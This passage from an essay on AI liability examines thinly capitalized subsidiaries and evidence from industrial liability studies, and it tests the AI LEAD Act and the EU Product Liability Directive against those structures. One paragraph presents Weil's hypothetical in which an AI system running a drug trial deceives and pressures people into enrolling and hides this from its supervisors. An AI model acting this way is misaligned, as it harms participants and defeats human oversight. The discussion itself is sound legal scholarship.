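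The Supreme Court added that a parent might owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it didn't do so. A developer that publishes a safety policy for its whole group and then leaves a subsidiary alone could therefore owe a duty in England while doing nothing to meet it. The victims would still have to prove that the parent was careless, and A&O Shearman says there is surprisingly little guidance on that, because cases tend to settle once a duty looks possible. Vedanta also settled, without admitting liability.

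The lawsuit against BHP over the Fundão dam in Brazil has gone further. The dam collapsed in November 2015, killing 19 people and flooding towns downstream. It belonged to Samarco, a joint venture between the miner Vale and BHP's Brazilian subsidiary, according to Newswav's *Mining giant BHP loses bid to appeal over deadly dam collapse*. BHP's parent companies were therefore at least two steps up the ownership chain from Samarco, which ran the dam.

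More than 600,000 claimants sued BHP in London. Serle Court's *Permission to appeal refused in landmark Brazilian dam litigation* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the High Court held BHP strictly liable under Brazilian environmental law and at fault under Brazil's civil code. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal. 2TG's *Court of Appeal Refuses Permission to Appeal Mariana Dam Case* (2026) explains that English judges treat foreign law as a question of fact, which makes findings about it hard to overturn.

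The result shows that the protection a subsidiary gives can depend on where the harm happens. If Larkspur's agents caused a failure in Brazil, the victims might be able to use a rule that makes the parent liable without piercing the corporate veil. The result doesn't establish that BHP would have lost under English law, or that an American court would have reached the same conclusion.

They might also wait a very long time. The claim is worth up to £36 billion, but no court has yet decided what BHP must pay. *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation* (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026) reports that one investment firm refinanced €178 million of the claimants' legal funding in 2023 and has since put in hundreds of millions more. That firm and an earlier funder now back rival legal teams. *Justiça inglesa mantém escritório em ação bilionária da tragédia de Mariana*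 (Caixeta, 2026) reports that the English court blocked a change of lawyers in October. Law360's *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says* reports that BHP complained the dispute has disrupted preparations for the trial on compensation, 11 years after the dam collapsed.

### What would help or hurt a claim against an AI parent

A victim's lawyer would want to know these things early, because they affect whether suing the parent is worth the expense.

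| Fact to establish | Recovery more likely | Recovery less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained and tested the model | The parent's own researchers | The subsidiary's researchers, with their own budget |
| Who could stop a launch | A parent executive with no job at the subsidiary | The subsidiary's managers, who sometimes used that power |
| How the subsidiary was funded | Far too little for risks the group already knew about | Enough for expected losses, plus insurance |
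| Where its money went | A large payout shortly before the failure | Modest dividends many years earlier |
| What happened afterwards | A sister company took the staff and customers | An outsider paid a fair price in cash |

On the first two, the largest developers look easier to reach than Larkspur Group. If Florida's account of OpenAI is right, a victim could bring direct claims against both the company that builds ChatGPT and the nonprofit parent that publishes the rules for its models, but would have to prove separately that each was careless. At SpaceX, much would depend on whether the parent's staff run Grok's safety work or the AI subsidiary still has its own staff for it.

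The harder case is a company that buys a small AI developer and leaves it alone. The developer trains its own model, employs its own safety staff and keeps its own accounts, and the buyer does little more than appoint directors and collect dividends. People harmed by the developer would have trouble using any of these routes, however rich the buyer was.

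## What firms in other industries did when liability rose

Larkspur's figures suggest that a company could save money by splitting up, but they don't show how often real companies do it. Although nobody has measured this among AI developers, economists have measured it in other industries, mostly ones that handle oil or dangerous chemicals.

Their studies cover reorganization, reduced care, and unpaid victims, which are easy to confuse. If Larkspur moves its agents into a subsidiary with $2 billion, it has reorganized. If it then skips the monitoring, it is taking less care. Victims go unpaid only if a failure also happens, which at a 2% yearly chance is about once in 50 years. Any one of these can happen without the others. A company might create the subsidiary for tax reasons and keep the monitoring, or never reorganize and still be too poor to pay.

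### Small companies in hazardous trades

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines work that can make employees ill many years later. By the time the employees sue, the damages may be huge, and the company that exposed them may have closed. A large company therefore has reason to contract such work out to small firms instead of doing it itself.

Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression to link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors of the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Safer sectors in effect served as the comparison. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, quotes their estimate that the wish to evade liability caused "roughly a 20 percent increase" in the number of small corporations.

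This is indirect evidence of reorganization, because a count of new companies doesn't show whether manufacturers closed dangerous processes and hired small firms to run them. Anything else that favoured small firms in risky sectors during those years would also have raised the count. Federal workplace safety regulation, which began in 1971, is an obvious candidate. If inspectors bothered small firms less, a manufacturer had reason to contract out dangerous work even if it didn't fear lawsuits. The 20% is also a share of companies, and the new ones may have done only a little of the hazardous work.

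Brooks describes two narrower studies with similar findings. Barney and colleagues (1992) found that companies facing more liability for employees' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to outsource stages of production than to do everything themselves. Rebitzer (1995) found that petrochemical companies commonly left the safety training and supervision of some workers to contractors, even though the companies were often better placed to do it. Larkspur Group would do much the same if it left safety decisions to a subsidiary that understood the model less well.

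### Oil companies after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the basic federal limit on liability for a spill from $250,000 to $10 million, with higher limits for large ships. It also let states add their own liability, and most coastal states set no limit. A tanker owners' association warned Congress that single-ship companies with few assets would replace responsible shippers.

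Brooks tested that prediction with shipping records from the US Army Corps of Engineers for 1982 to 1996. He compared the roughly 20 largest oil companies, the majors, with the independent shippers they could hire instead. The majors carried 29% of the crude oil moved by water within the United States in 1989, 62% in 1990 and 67% in 1992. In Britain, where the law hadn't changed much, the majors' shipments rose 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year. Brooks also found little sign that oil had moved to pipelines or that independents had left the market.

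He reasons that a shipper with no money is a poor choice for an oil company that might have to pay anyway. American companies usually aren't liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but they can be, for example when they keep control of the work. Some states also made the cargo's owner liable for spills.

Suppose Larkspur, as a single company with $30 billion, could hand its agents to an outside operator that had $2 billion and would skip the monitoring whatever the contract said. Under strict liability, keeping the agents still costs Larkspur $300 million a year in monitoring and expected damages. The operator would charge Larkspur for the $40 million a year it expected to pay in damages. If courts always made Larkspur cover the damages the operator couldn't pay, Larkspur would expect to pay another $360 million a year. Handing over the agents therefore saves money only if the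 chance of Larkspur having to cover those damages is below 72%. If a failure could do $30 billion of damage instead of $20 billion, the threshold falls to 64%. Higher liability can lead a rich company to keep dangerous work in-house, as long as it has a good chance of having to pay for a contractor's accidents.

The timing of the change is a problem for Brooks, though. The president signed the Act on 18 August 1990. If the majors had carried 29% until that day and every barrel afterwards, their share for the year would have been about 55%, still less than 62%, so some of the change must have come earlier. Companies may have acted in anticipation, but the majors' share of the American tanker fleet hardly moved between 1989 and 1991. A change in which company the records listed as a ship's operator could also have produced the jump. Brooks found a similar jump when he tracked the 20 largest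 operators of 1990, but he used the same records.

The majors' share of the fleet later rose, from 30% in 1990 to 42% in 1996. Their own capacity fell by about an eighth, but the independents' fleet shrank faster.

Brooks's count of the majors also includes their subsidiaries, so it can't show whether they separated shipping from the group's other assets. He reports that many oil companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon's became SeaRiver, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. Exxon said the Act was one reason for the new name but denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Gabison (2012), in *Limited Solution To A Dangerous Problem*, notes that Exxon transferred the *Valdez* to SeaRiver. The oil companies may therefore have kept shipping within the group while protecting the group's other assets from liability.

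Outside the United States, the major oil companies were giving up tankers. Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker ownership reflects fear of penalties* (1996) reported that they were increasingly giving up ownership worldwide while demanding higher safety standards from the operators they hired. Their share of the world fleet fell from 13% in 1989 to 9% in 1997, but that share had been falling since the 1970s, so new liability can't explain the whole decline.

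Wood's dissertation, *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, provides better evidence for Brooks's explanation by comparing ports in different states. Tankers owned by major oil companies were more likely than other tankers to call at ports where state law made the cargo's owner liable for spills. Brooks couldn't separate the effect of larger damages from the effect of holding more companies liable, because both increased at once. Wood's comparison better isolates the effect of holding more companies liable, although the majors may simply have had more refineries in those states.

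The tanker business also became safer. By Brooks's figures, tankers and barges spilled an average of 3.8 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988, and 0.8 million a year from 1991 to 1996. The amount of crude moving by water fell too, but by much less. Liability probably caused some of the drop in spills, since oil companies began inspecting the ships they hired much more closely. But the Act also began phasing in double hulls, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of liability alone.

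### Pollution after *Bestfoods*

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that protecting parent companies from liability reduces care. It studies *Bestfoods*, the 1998 ruling that a parent must pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic site only if the parent ran the site itself or a court pierces the corporate veil.

Before the ruling, federal appeals courts in some regions could hold a parent liable merely because it controlled the subsidiary, or was able to. Courts in other regions already required the plaintiff to pierce the veil. *Bestfoods* therefore gave parents new protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second, which Akey and Appel used as the comparison group. They used factories' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1994 to 2003, covering nearly 7,000 parent companies. They compared factories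 with the same parent and allowed for changes over time in the use of each chemical.

Ground pollution rose 5% to 9% at factories whose parent companies were newly protected, relative to the others. Production and employment didn't measurably change. The factories also made about 15% to 17% fewer improvements to equipment and processes that would have reduced pollution, so they seem to have polluted more because they spent less on preventing it.

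Several details fit Shavell's model. The extra pollution came from subsidiaries that were slower to pay their suppliers, and these subsidiaries are the most likely to run out of money after an accident. The increase was just as large for chemicals known to harm people as for other chemicals. Pollution from factories without a parent company didn't change, so it is hard to attribute the increase to a regional boom or a shift in local attitudes.

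Akey and Appel also checked whether companies had just moved chemicals from one region to another, and found a similar rise when they added up each parent's use of a chemical across its factories. It is harder to rule out that the EPA pursued nearly insolvent subsidiaries less after *Bestfoods* because it could no longer expect their parents to pay. Factories might then have been responding to weaker enforcement, which would still be a result of protecting parents, but an indirect one. The factories also reported their own pollution, although the EPA can penalise false reports.

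This finding is about how much care firms took, because the subsidiaries already existed. There is also weak evidence that firms reorganized. The share of subsidiaries with high-risk credit scores rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have left the subsidiaries with less money, or the subsidiaries may have run into trouble on their own. Akey and Appel found no clear increase in closures.

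The effect is much smaller than in Larkspur's case, where dividing the company doubles the expected harm. That isn't surprising, since the 5% to 9% figure is an average that includes many subsidiaries able to pay for their own clean-ups, and other environmental rules still applied to all of them. Larkspur's choice is also all or nothing, while a factory can cut back a little.

A simpler comparison gives a larger figure, with each extra layer in a corporate group associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. But companies with dirtier factories may be more likely to add layers, so this doesn't show that the layers caused the pollution.

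### Who went unpaid

New York's taxi industry is the clearest example of victims going unpaid. Large fleet owners borrowed against their medallions and divided their cabs among companies with two or three medallions each. Che and Spier report that many people injured by cabs won in court and then couldn't collect. Taxi and livery accidents rose 41% in the 1990s, but nobody compared these cabs with better-funded ones, so the rise may have had nothing to do with how owners structured their companies.

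Victims can also go unpaid when nobody has tried to avoid liability. Akey and Appel list EPA clean-up claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three went bankrupt, and the agency recovered a fraction of what it claimed. The claims show how expensive pollution can be, but they aren't evidence that the companies had hidden any money.

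BP did pay after an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in April 2010 caused the largest oil spill in American history. The Coast Guard named a subsidiary, BP Exploration & Production, as a responsible party. Within two months BP had promised a $20 billion fund for claims, the same amount as in Trout's test. By 2012 it had spent about $22 billion on clean-up and payments to people and businesses. Gabison suggests that BP was trying to win back goodwill. BP also had the money and wanted to keep drilling in the United States, so its response is a poor guide to what a small company would do.

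The evidence divides up as follows.

| Evidence | Did companies reorganize? | Did they take less care? | Did victims go unpaid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringleb and Wiggins | Probably, by leaving hazardous work to small firms | Not measured | Not measured |
| Brooks | Yes, but the majors did more of their own shipping | No, spills fell | Not measured |
| Wood | Majors used their own ships more where cargo owners were liable | Not measured | Not measured |
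| Akey and Appel | Only a hint | Yes | Not measured in their main tests |
| New York taxis, from Che and Spier | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

None of these studies tracks whether the same companies reorganized, then took less care, and then left victims unpaid. The evidence from the oil majors, like White's accounting data, gives little support to LoPucki's prediction that big companies would strip themselves of assets.

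### How far this applies to AI developers

Applying any of this evidence to AI is inference. Some differences between frontier developers and oil and chemical companies make separation harder, and others make it easier.

AI developers' need for capital makes it harder for them to avoid liability by holding few assets. Investors won't put tens of billions of dollars into training a model unless their company will own the result, and a company that owns a valuable model has a lot to lose. But selling agents takes far less money than training the model behind them, so the need for capital is less of an obstacle to selling them through a subsidiary with few assets.

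Shared staff and models are a bigger obstacle. A chemical plant has its own site, managers and workers, and can run for years without much help from headquarters. Larkspur's agents depend on researchers who work for the whole group and whose safety decisions can make the parent liable. By Brooks's reasoning, that should encourage Larkspur to keep the agents and monitor them properly. But the 72% threshold is high, and if Larkspur thought its chance of having to pay was nearer 40%, fear of lawsuits alone wouldn't stop it from handing the work to someone else.

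Concern for its reputation might stop Larkspur from handing risky work to an outside company. Texaco could take its name off its tankers because drivers don't care whose ship brought their petrol. Larkspur's customers want agents that run on Larkspur's model, and they would know whose model had failed. Hiring an outsider may not protect a well-known company anyway. The French oil company Total hired the *Erika*, which sank in 1999. The public blamed Total, and a French court fined it €375,000.

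Putting risky operations in a separate company is easier with software than with ships. Exxon had to transfer ships to SeaRiver, where victims could seize them, and a ship can belong to only one company at a time. Larkspur could license the same weights to ten subsidiaries. If one went bankrupt, its victims could not seize the licensed weights, and the other nine would still have the model.

The size and rarity of AI disasters also favour separation. American tankers and barges had about 700 spills in 1990, so insurers and oil companies could see which operators were careless. A developer with a 2% yearly chance of disaster may look safe for decades. Brooks's effect also stops growing once the possible harm exceeds what the rich company owns. Larkspur can't lose more than its $30 billion, so the threshold for it never falls below 60%, however large the harm.

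Ringleb and Wiggins's result probably applies least to AI. It depends on diseases that take years to appear, which gives a company time to close. Victims of a break-in by an AI agent may know within days. The result would apply better to a flaw that an AI model had written into thousands of other companies' programs and that nobody noticed for ten years.

Akey and Appel's result seems the most relevant to large developers, because the behavior it describes doesn't require a new company or a plan to escape liability. A developer that already has subsidiaries could respond to stronger liability protection by spending a little less on safety in the ones least able to pay. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since its corporate structure wouldn't change. Deliberately setting up a separate company to avoid liability seems more likely among small deployers, which have less capital to raise and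 less reputation to protect.

These guesses will be hard to test. Akey and Appel could compare factories under different courts, and Wood could compare ports in different states. But an AI developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so a strict law in one state may change how the developer behaves in all of them, leaving researchers with no comparison group. Deployers that work in only one state, such as local hospitals and utilities, may be easier to study.

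## Testing liability laws and bills against these structures

The major oil companies' own tankers called more often at ports in states that made the cargo's owner liable for spills, and chemical groups spent less on preventing pollution after the Supreme Court protected parent companies. Whom a rule holds liable can therefore matter as much as how strict the rule is. Four questions help to show how an AI liability rule would cope with the structures Larkspur could use:

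- Can victims use it to reach a parent company?
- Does anyone else have to pay if the developer is insolvent?
- Does it cover open-weight releases?
- Can a contract defeat a victim's claim?

### Negligence and strict liability as they stand

Under ordinary American tort law, the first two answers are the same for negligence and strict liability. Victims can hold Larkspur Group liable only for its own conduct, through an agency relationship, or by piercing the corporate veil. If Larkspur Agents can't pay, victims can recover only from others who are themselves liable, and in some states each of those owes only its own share of the damages.

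Negligence and strict liability differ more on open releases, since negligence covers free releases and strict liability may not. Under either standard, a contract can't defeat a claim by someone who isn't a party to it.

So replacing negligence with strict liability wouldn't help against a thin subsidiary. It could make such a subsidiary more attractive, since splitting the company saved Larkspur's shareholders $260 million a year under strict liability but only $60 million under negligence.

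### Punitive damages after a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) supports strict liability, partly because courts wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in such a technical field. He also thinks it would push developers to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence only requires them to use established ones. But he accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for, so he would go further than strict liability.

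He proposes charging for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident suggests that things could have gone much worse. The charge would be punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victims lost.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. That is $2 billion of expected harm, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

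Under existing law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove against an AI developer. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they can't override the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would satisfy due process if their ratio to ordinary damages went beyond single digits. Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. At nine times, it would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the risk it is supposed to cover.

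The example also leaves out how often deployments this risky lead to a smaller accident, which would serve as a warning. If all of them did, a $2 billion award would make developers bear the whole $2 billion. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect.

### Could a thin subsidiary pay the award?

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to have a maximum of about $10 billion, and that he would start by treating larger harms as uninsurable. Under this approach, a developer that could show it had $100 billion of coverage would face punitive damages only for risks above that amount. Presumably Larkspur could make a similar argument about the $20 billion failure if it had $30 billion in one company, since it could pay for the failure in full. Larkspur Agents couldn't make that argument because it has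 only $2 billion.

Suppose the agents have a 10% chance each year of causing a $400 million loss like the warehouse break-in, and a 2% chance of causing the $20 billion failure. The larger failure accounts for $400 million of expected harm a year. To recover that amount through awards for the smaller break-ins, courts would have to add $4 billion in punitive damages to each one, for a total award of $4.4 billion. Larkspur Agents could pay less than half. The warehouse owners might still recover their actual losses, because punitive damages rank behind ordinary unsecured claims in an American bankruptcy liquidation.

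But the award could change the subsidiary's behaviour even though the subsidiary can't pay it in full. Suppose the $100 million of monitoring halves both risks. Under strict liability without punitive damages, the monitoring would save Larkspur Agents $40 million a year, so the subsidiary would skip it. With punitive damages, either event would cost the subsidiary its whole $2 billion. The monitoring would cut the combined chance from 12% to 6%, saving $120 million a year, so the subsidiary would buy it.

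| Structure | Yearly cost to shareholders without punitive damages | Yearly cost with them |
|---|---|---|
| One company with $30 billion | $320 million, with monitoring | $320 million, with monitoring |
| Thin subsidiary with $2 billion | $80 million, without monitoring | $220 million, with monitoring |

Splitting the company would save shareholders $100 million a year instead of $240 million. Larkspur Group could recover some of the difference by leaving the subsidiary with even less money. If the subsidiary had $1.5 billion, the monitoring would save it only $90 million, and it would skip the monitoring again.

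### Trout's objections

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) argues that Weil's plan uses punitive damages in such a novel way that it may be unconstitutional, and that it would require a change across all of tort law. He also doubts that there will be many smaller accidents that clearly signal a catastrophic risk. Where there are, he expects courts' estimates of the risk to be improvised and to vary widely. He thinks the threat of punitive damages is so indirect that developers might prefer to spend their money on good lawyers. He would rather have developers pay risk-based fees to the government in advance.

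Weil (2024) concedes part of the second objection in *The limits of liability*. He accepts that his mechanism wouldn't deter a catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents.

Weil told Filan that juries in different courts needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. That works for a company that can pay any likely award, but not for a thin subsidiary. Suppose juries were equally likely to award $1 billion or $7.8 billion after a break-in, which still averages $4.4 billion. Larkspur Agents would pay $1 billion in one case and its whole $2 billion in the other, or $1.5 billion on average. The monitoring would then save it $95 million a year instead of $120 million, which is just too little to cover the cost, even though the average award is the same.

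Developers could also prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose Larkspur Agents could spend $50 million a year on a filter that halved the break-ins but did nothing about the $20 billion failure. The filter would save the company $100 million a year, a better return than the monitoring. Once it had the filter, the monitoring would save only another $70 million, so it wouldn't buy both. In an online discussion, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees this is a danger. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another difficult number.

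### How Weil's plan does on the four questions

Weil's plan reaches parent companies better than ordinary law does, because it would treat both training and deploying advanced models as abnormally dangerous. If one company trained a model, a second retrained it for a task and a third sold it, he told Filan, victims could potentially sue all three. In most states, they could then collect everything from whichever had the money. If Larkspur Group trained the model, it would therefore be liable for harm the agents caused, even without evidence of carelessness. It could avoid this by having the subsidiary do the training, but then the subsidiary might no longer be thin.

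If everyone in the chain is poor, victims depend on the compulsory insurance that Weil also supports. Weil notes that a judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm happened, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

The plan covers some harm from open releases. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its models to build a bioweapon, but not if its release helped rival developers catch up and that pushed another company to rush out a dangerous model. He thinks harms like the second may require some direct regulation of open releases. A contract wouldn't stop outsiders from suing in any of these cases.

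### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or, under strict liability, a defect that makes an AI system unreasonably dangerous.

Section 3 defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. The word "owns" could defeat the Larkspur structure in which Larkspur Group owns the weights and licenses them to its subsidiary. The group would count as a developer, so victims could sue it without piercing the veil. OpenAI Holdings would also count if Florida is right that it owns OpenAI's core technology. A parent that owns only the subsidiary's shares probably wouldn't count, but then the subsidiary would own the weights, and victims could seize them.

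Another clause makes this less certain by providing that a deployer licensing an AI system isn't liable merely for owning or using it. The clause seems meant to protect customers, but a parent company that licensed out its model might try to invoke it.

If the warehouse owners are companies, they might not be able to sue under the bill at all. Section 301 lets individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue. It doesn't mention companies, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The owners might have to rely on state law instead.

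### When the developer can't pay

Under Section 302, a deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been if the developer isn't in the lawsuit because it is insolvent, is outside the court's jurisdiction, or can't otherwise be made to answer for the harm. The bill's definition of a deployer includes any business that uses an AI system for itself. The factory that asked the agent to cut its electricity bill might therefore be liable in Larkspur's place, along with the software firm.

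This gives rich deployers a reason to check a developer's finances before buying. A utility with $50 billion wouldn't want to run agents from a start-up if it could end up owing everything the start-up couldn't pay.

Under the same section, courts must dismiss a deployer that did nothing wrong if the developer is in the case and can pay. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, describes this as a test of whether the developer is insolvent. The bill's own test is whether the developer could "satisfy any likely judgment", which goes further and covers thinly capitalized subsidiaries. Larkspur Agents has $2 billion and no unpaid bills, so it isn't obviously insolvent, but it couldn't satisfy a $20 billion judgment.

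But keeping the deployer in the case doesn't make it liable. The stand-in rule applies only if the developer "is not a party". If victims sue Larkspur Agents and the utility together, the court can't dismiss the utility, but the bill doesn't clearly make the utility pay what Larkspur Agents can't. Victims might do better to leave Larkspur Agents out of the suit and argue that it can't be made to answer for the harm. It would be simpler to amend the bill so that the deployer owes whatever the developer fails to pay.

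Even with that amendment, the rule works only if somebody in the chain has money. These figures assume that courts apply the stand-in rule generously, that no parent counts as a developer, and that the agents have done $20 billion of harm.

| Developer | Deployer | Most that victims could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur as one company, $30 billion | Software firm, $500 million | In full, from Larkspur |
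| Larkspur Agents, $2 billion | Utility, $50 billion | In full, mostly from the utility |
| Larkspur Agents, $2 billion | Software firm, $500 million | 12.5 cents on the dollar |
| Foreign developer with no American assets | Software firm, $500 million | 2.5 cents on the dollar |

A deployer that has to pay damages in the developer's place can claim the money back from the developer. That helps if the developer was merely out of the court's reach, but not if it is bankrupt.

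### Contracts, open releases and foreign developers

Section 201 would make terms in a developer's contract with a deployer unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from a defective model. A cap of 12 months' fees could easily count as unreasonable when the loss is $20 billion. Without the $60 million cap, a bankrupt software firm could claim far more from Larkspur, and the firm's victims would share the money. The section doesn't mention indemnities, so Larkspur might still be able to require the firm to cover Larkspur's losses. The same limits would apply to terms offered to users.

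The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. It refers to "sale or distribution", so a free release seems to count. Developers aren't liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. An open licence normally authorizes changes, and any developer can anticipate that someone will remove the safeguards. Larkspur would therefore have trouble using this defence after an open release. The victims would still have to show that the model was Larkspur's.

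Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States before offering a model there, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop those that didn't. The agent would accept legal papers but wouldn't owe the damages or need to have any money, so the rule would make it easier to sue a foreign developer but no easier to collect from one. To collect, victims would need the stand-in rule.

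The problem also arises when the developer is American and the company using its model is foreign. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The local company can be found without a rule like section 302, but it may have less money than the developer to pay for the harm.

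The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Developers therefore couldn't avoid liability under the bill by releasing models before it became law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), applying the bill to earlier harm raises concerns about fairness and due process.

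The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. It isn't law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Two newer federal proposals deal with other parts of the problem. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help against a rich developer, but it wouldn't increase the amount a developer with few assets can pay.

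### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further than the United States by already adopting new rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It treats AI developers as manufacturers and software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product.

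It wouldn't help the warehouse owners, though. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, lost personal data, or damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. It doesn't cover the $400 million of spoiled stock. A patient who became ill after taking the spoiled medicine could claim, but the warehouse owners would need to rely on national law, such as negligence.

The Directive holds the makers of both the finished product and a defective component liable, and people who can claim may collect the full amount from either. If the software firm built a defective Larkspur model into its agent, Larkspur would be liable too, unless it could show that the fault lay in the firm's design or instructions. Leaving deployment to a poorer company therefore protects a developer less than it might in the United States. Larkspur would owe the full amount even if someone else,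 such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

A parent company can be liable under the Directive if it puts its name on the product. The Directive treats a company as the manufacturer if it presents itself as one through its name or trademark, or has the product designed or made for it. If Larkspur Agents sold its agents under Larkspur Group's brand with the group's permission, victims could argue that the parent was a manufacturer without having to show that it controlled the subsidiary. A group could avoid this by using an unrelated name, as Exxon did with SeaRiver, but it would lose the value of its brand.

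If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from its importer and its authorized representative. If neither exists in the EU, they can claim from a company that handles the product's warehousing or shipping. A distributor is liable if it can't name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month. These rules suit physical goods better than AI models. An American developer that sells access directly over the internet may have no importer or warehouse, and may not have needed to appoint a representative. If it does have an importer, that importer could be its own subsidiary with few assets.

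Under the Directive, neither contracts nor national law can limit what an injured person is owed, but companies can still divide the cost among themselves. A product maker can agree not to claim the money back from a small software supplier. The supplier's linked companies count toward its size, so Larkspur Agents wouldn't qualify just by having few employees.

### Later changes and open-source models

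Under the Directive, a manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that appeared after it released the product. The manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect came from an update, or from a missing safety update, while the product was still under its control. A manufacturer that can supply updates has control, so a developer that offers its model through an interface stays responsible for as long as the service runs.

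Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes its manufacturer. If a start-up retrained Larkspur's open model and sold the result, victims could sue the start-up. Larkspur would argue the defect arose later and outside its control. It could publish a safer version but couldn't make people use it, so a court would have to decide whether being able to publish one counts as being able to supply updates.

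The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. To count as open-source, software must have openly shared source code, and users must be free to run, change and redistribute it. A model released as weights alone, or with restrictions on use, might not qualify.

A release is commercial if the developer charges a price or collects personal data for other purposes, so even a free release can be commercial. It is less clear whether Larkspur would be liable if it gave its model away to win customers for its other products. The Directive covers free products supplied in the course of business, which suggests it would be, but the Directive also says that posting open software on a public repository normally isn't a commercial supply.

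The nonprofit funded by Larkspur would be in a stronger position. The Directive treats open-source releases by nonprofits as non-commercial in principle, so people harmed by a defect probably couldn't use it against the nonprofit. If the software firm built the free model into a paid product, the firm alone would be liable for the model's defects. With $500 million, it could pay for a few hundred serious injuries but not for a disaster. If a criminal ran the free model privately, there might be no manufacturer to sue.

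The Directive doesn't require companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of money. If everyone liable is insolvent or no longer exists, EU countries "may" use an existing compensation scheme or set up a new one, preferably without public money, though they don't have to. EU law makes more parties potentially liable than American law does, but victims have no guarantee of being paid if all those parties have too little money.

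### Which EU countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In about August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since caught up. Its parliament passed the new law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria is late, and its government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. An EU directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until a country adopts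 it, so victims in late countries may have to rely on the older rules until then.

The new rules also apply only to products put on the market after 8 December. A model released by then stays under the 1985 directive, but a substantial update counts as a new release. Developers update their models often, so this gap should close quickly.

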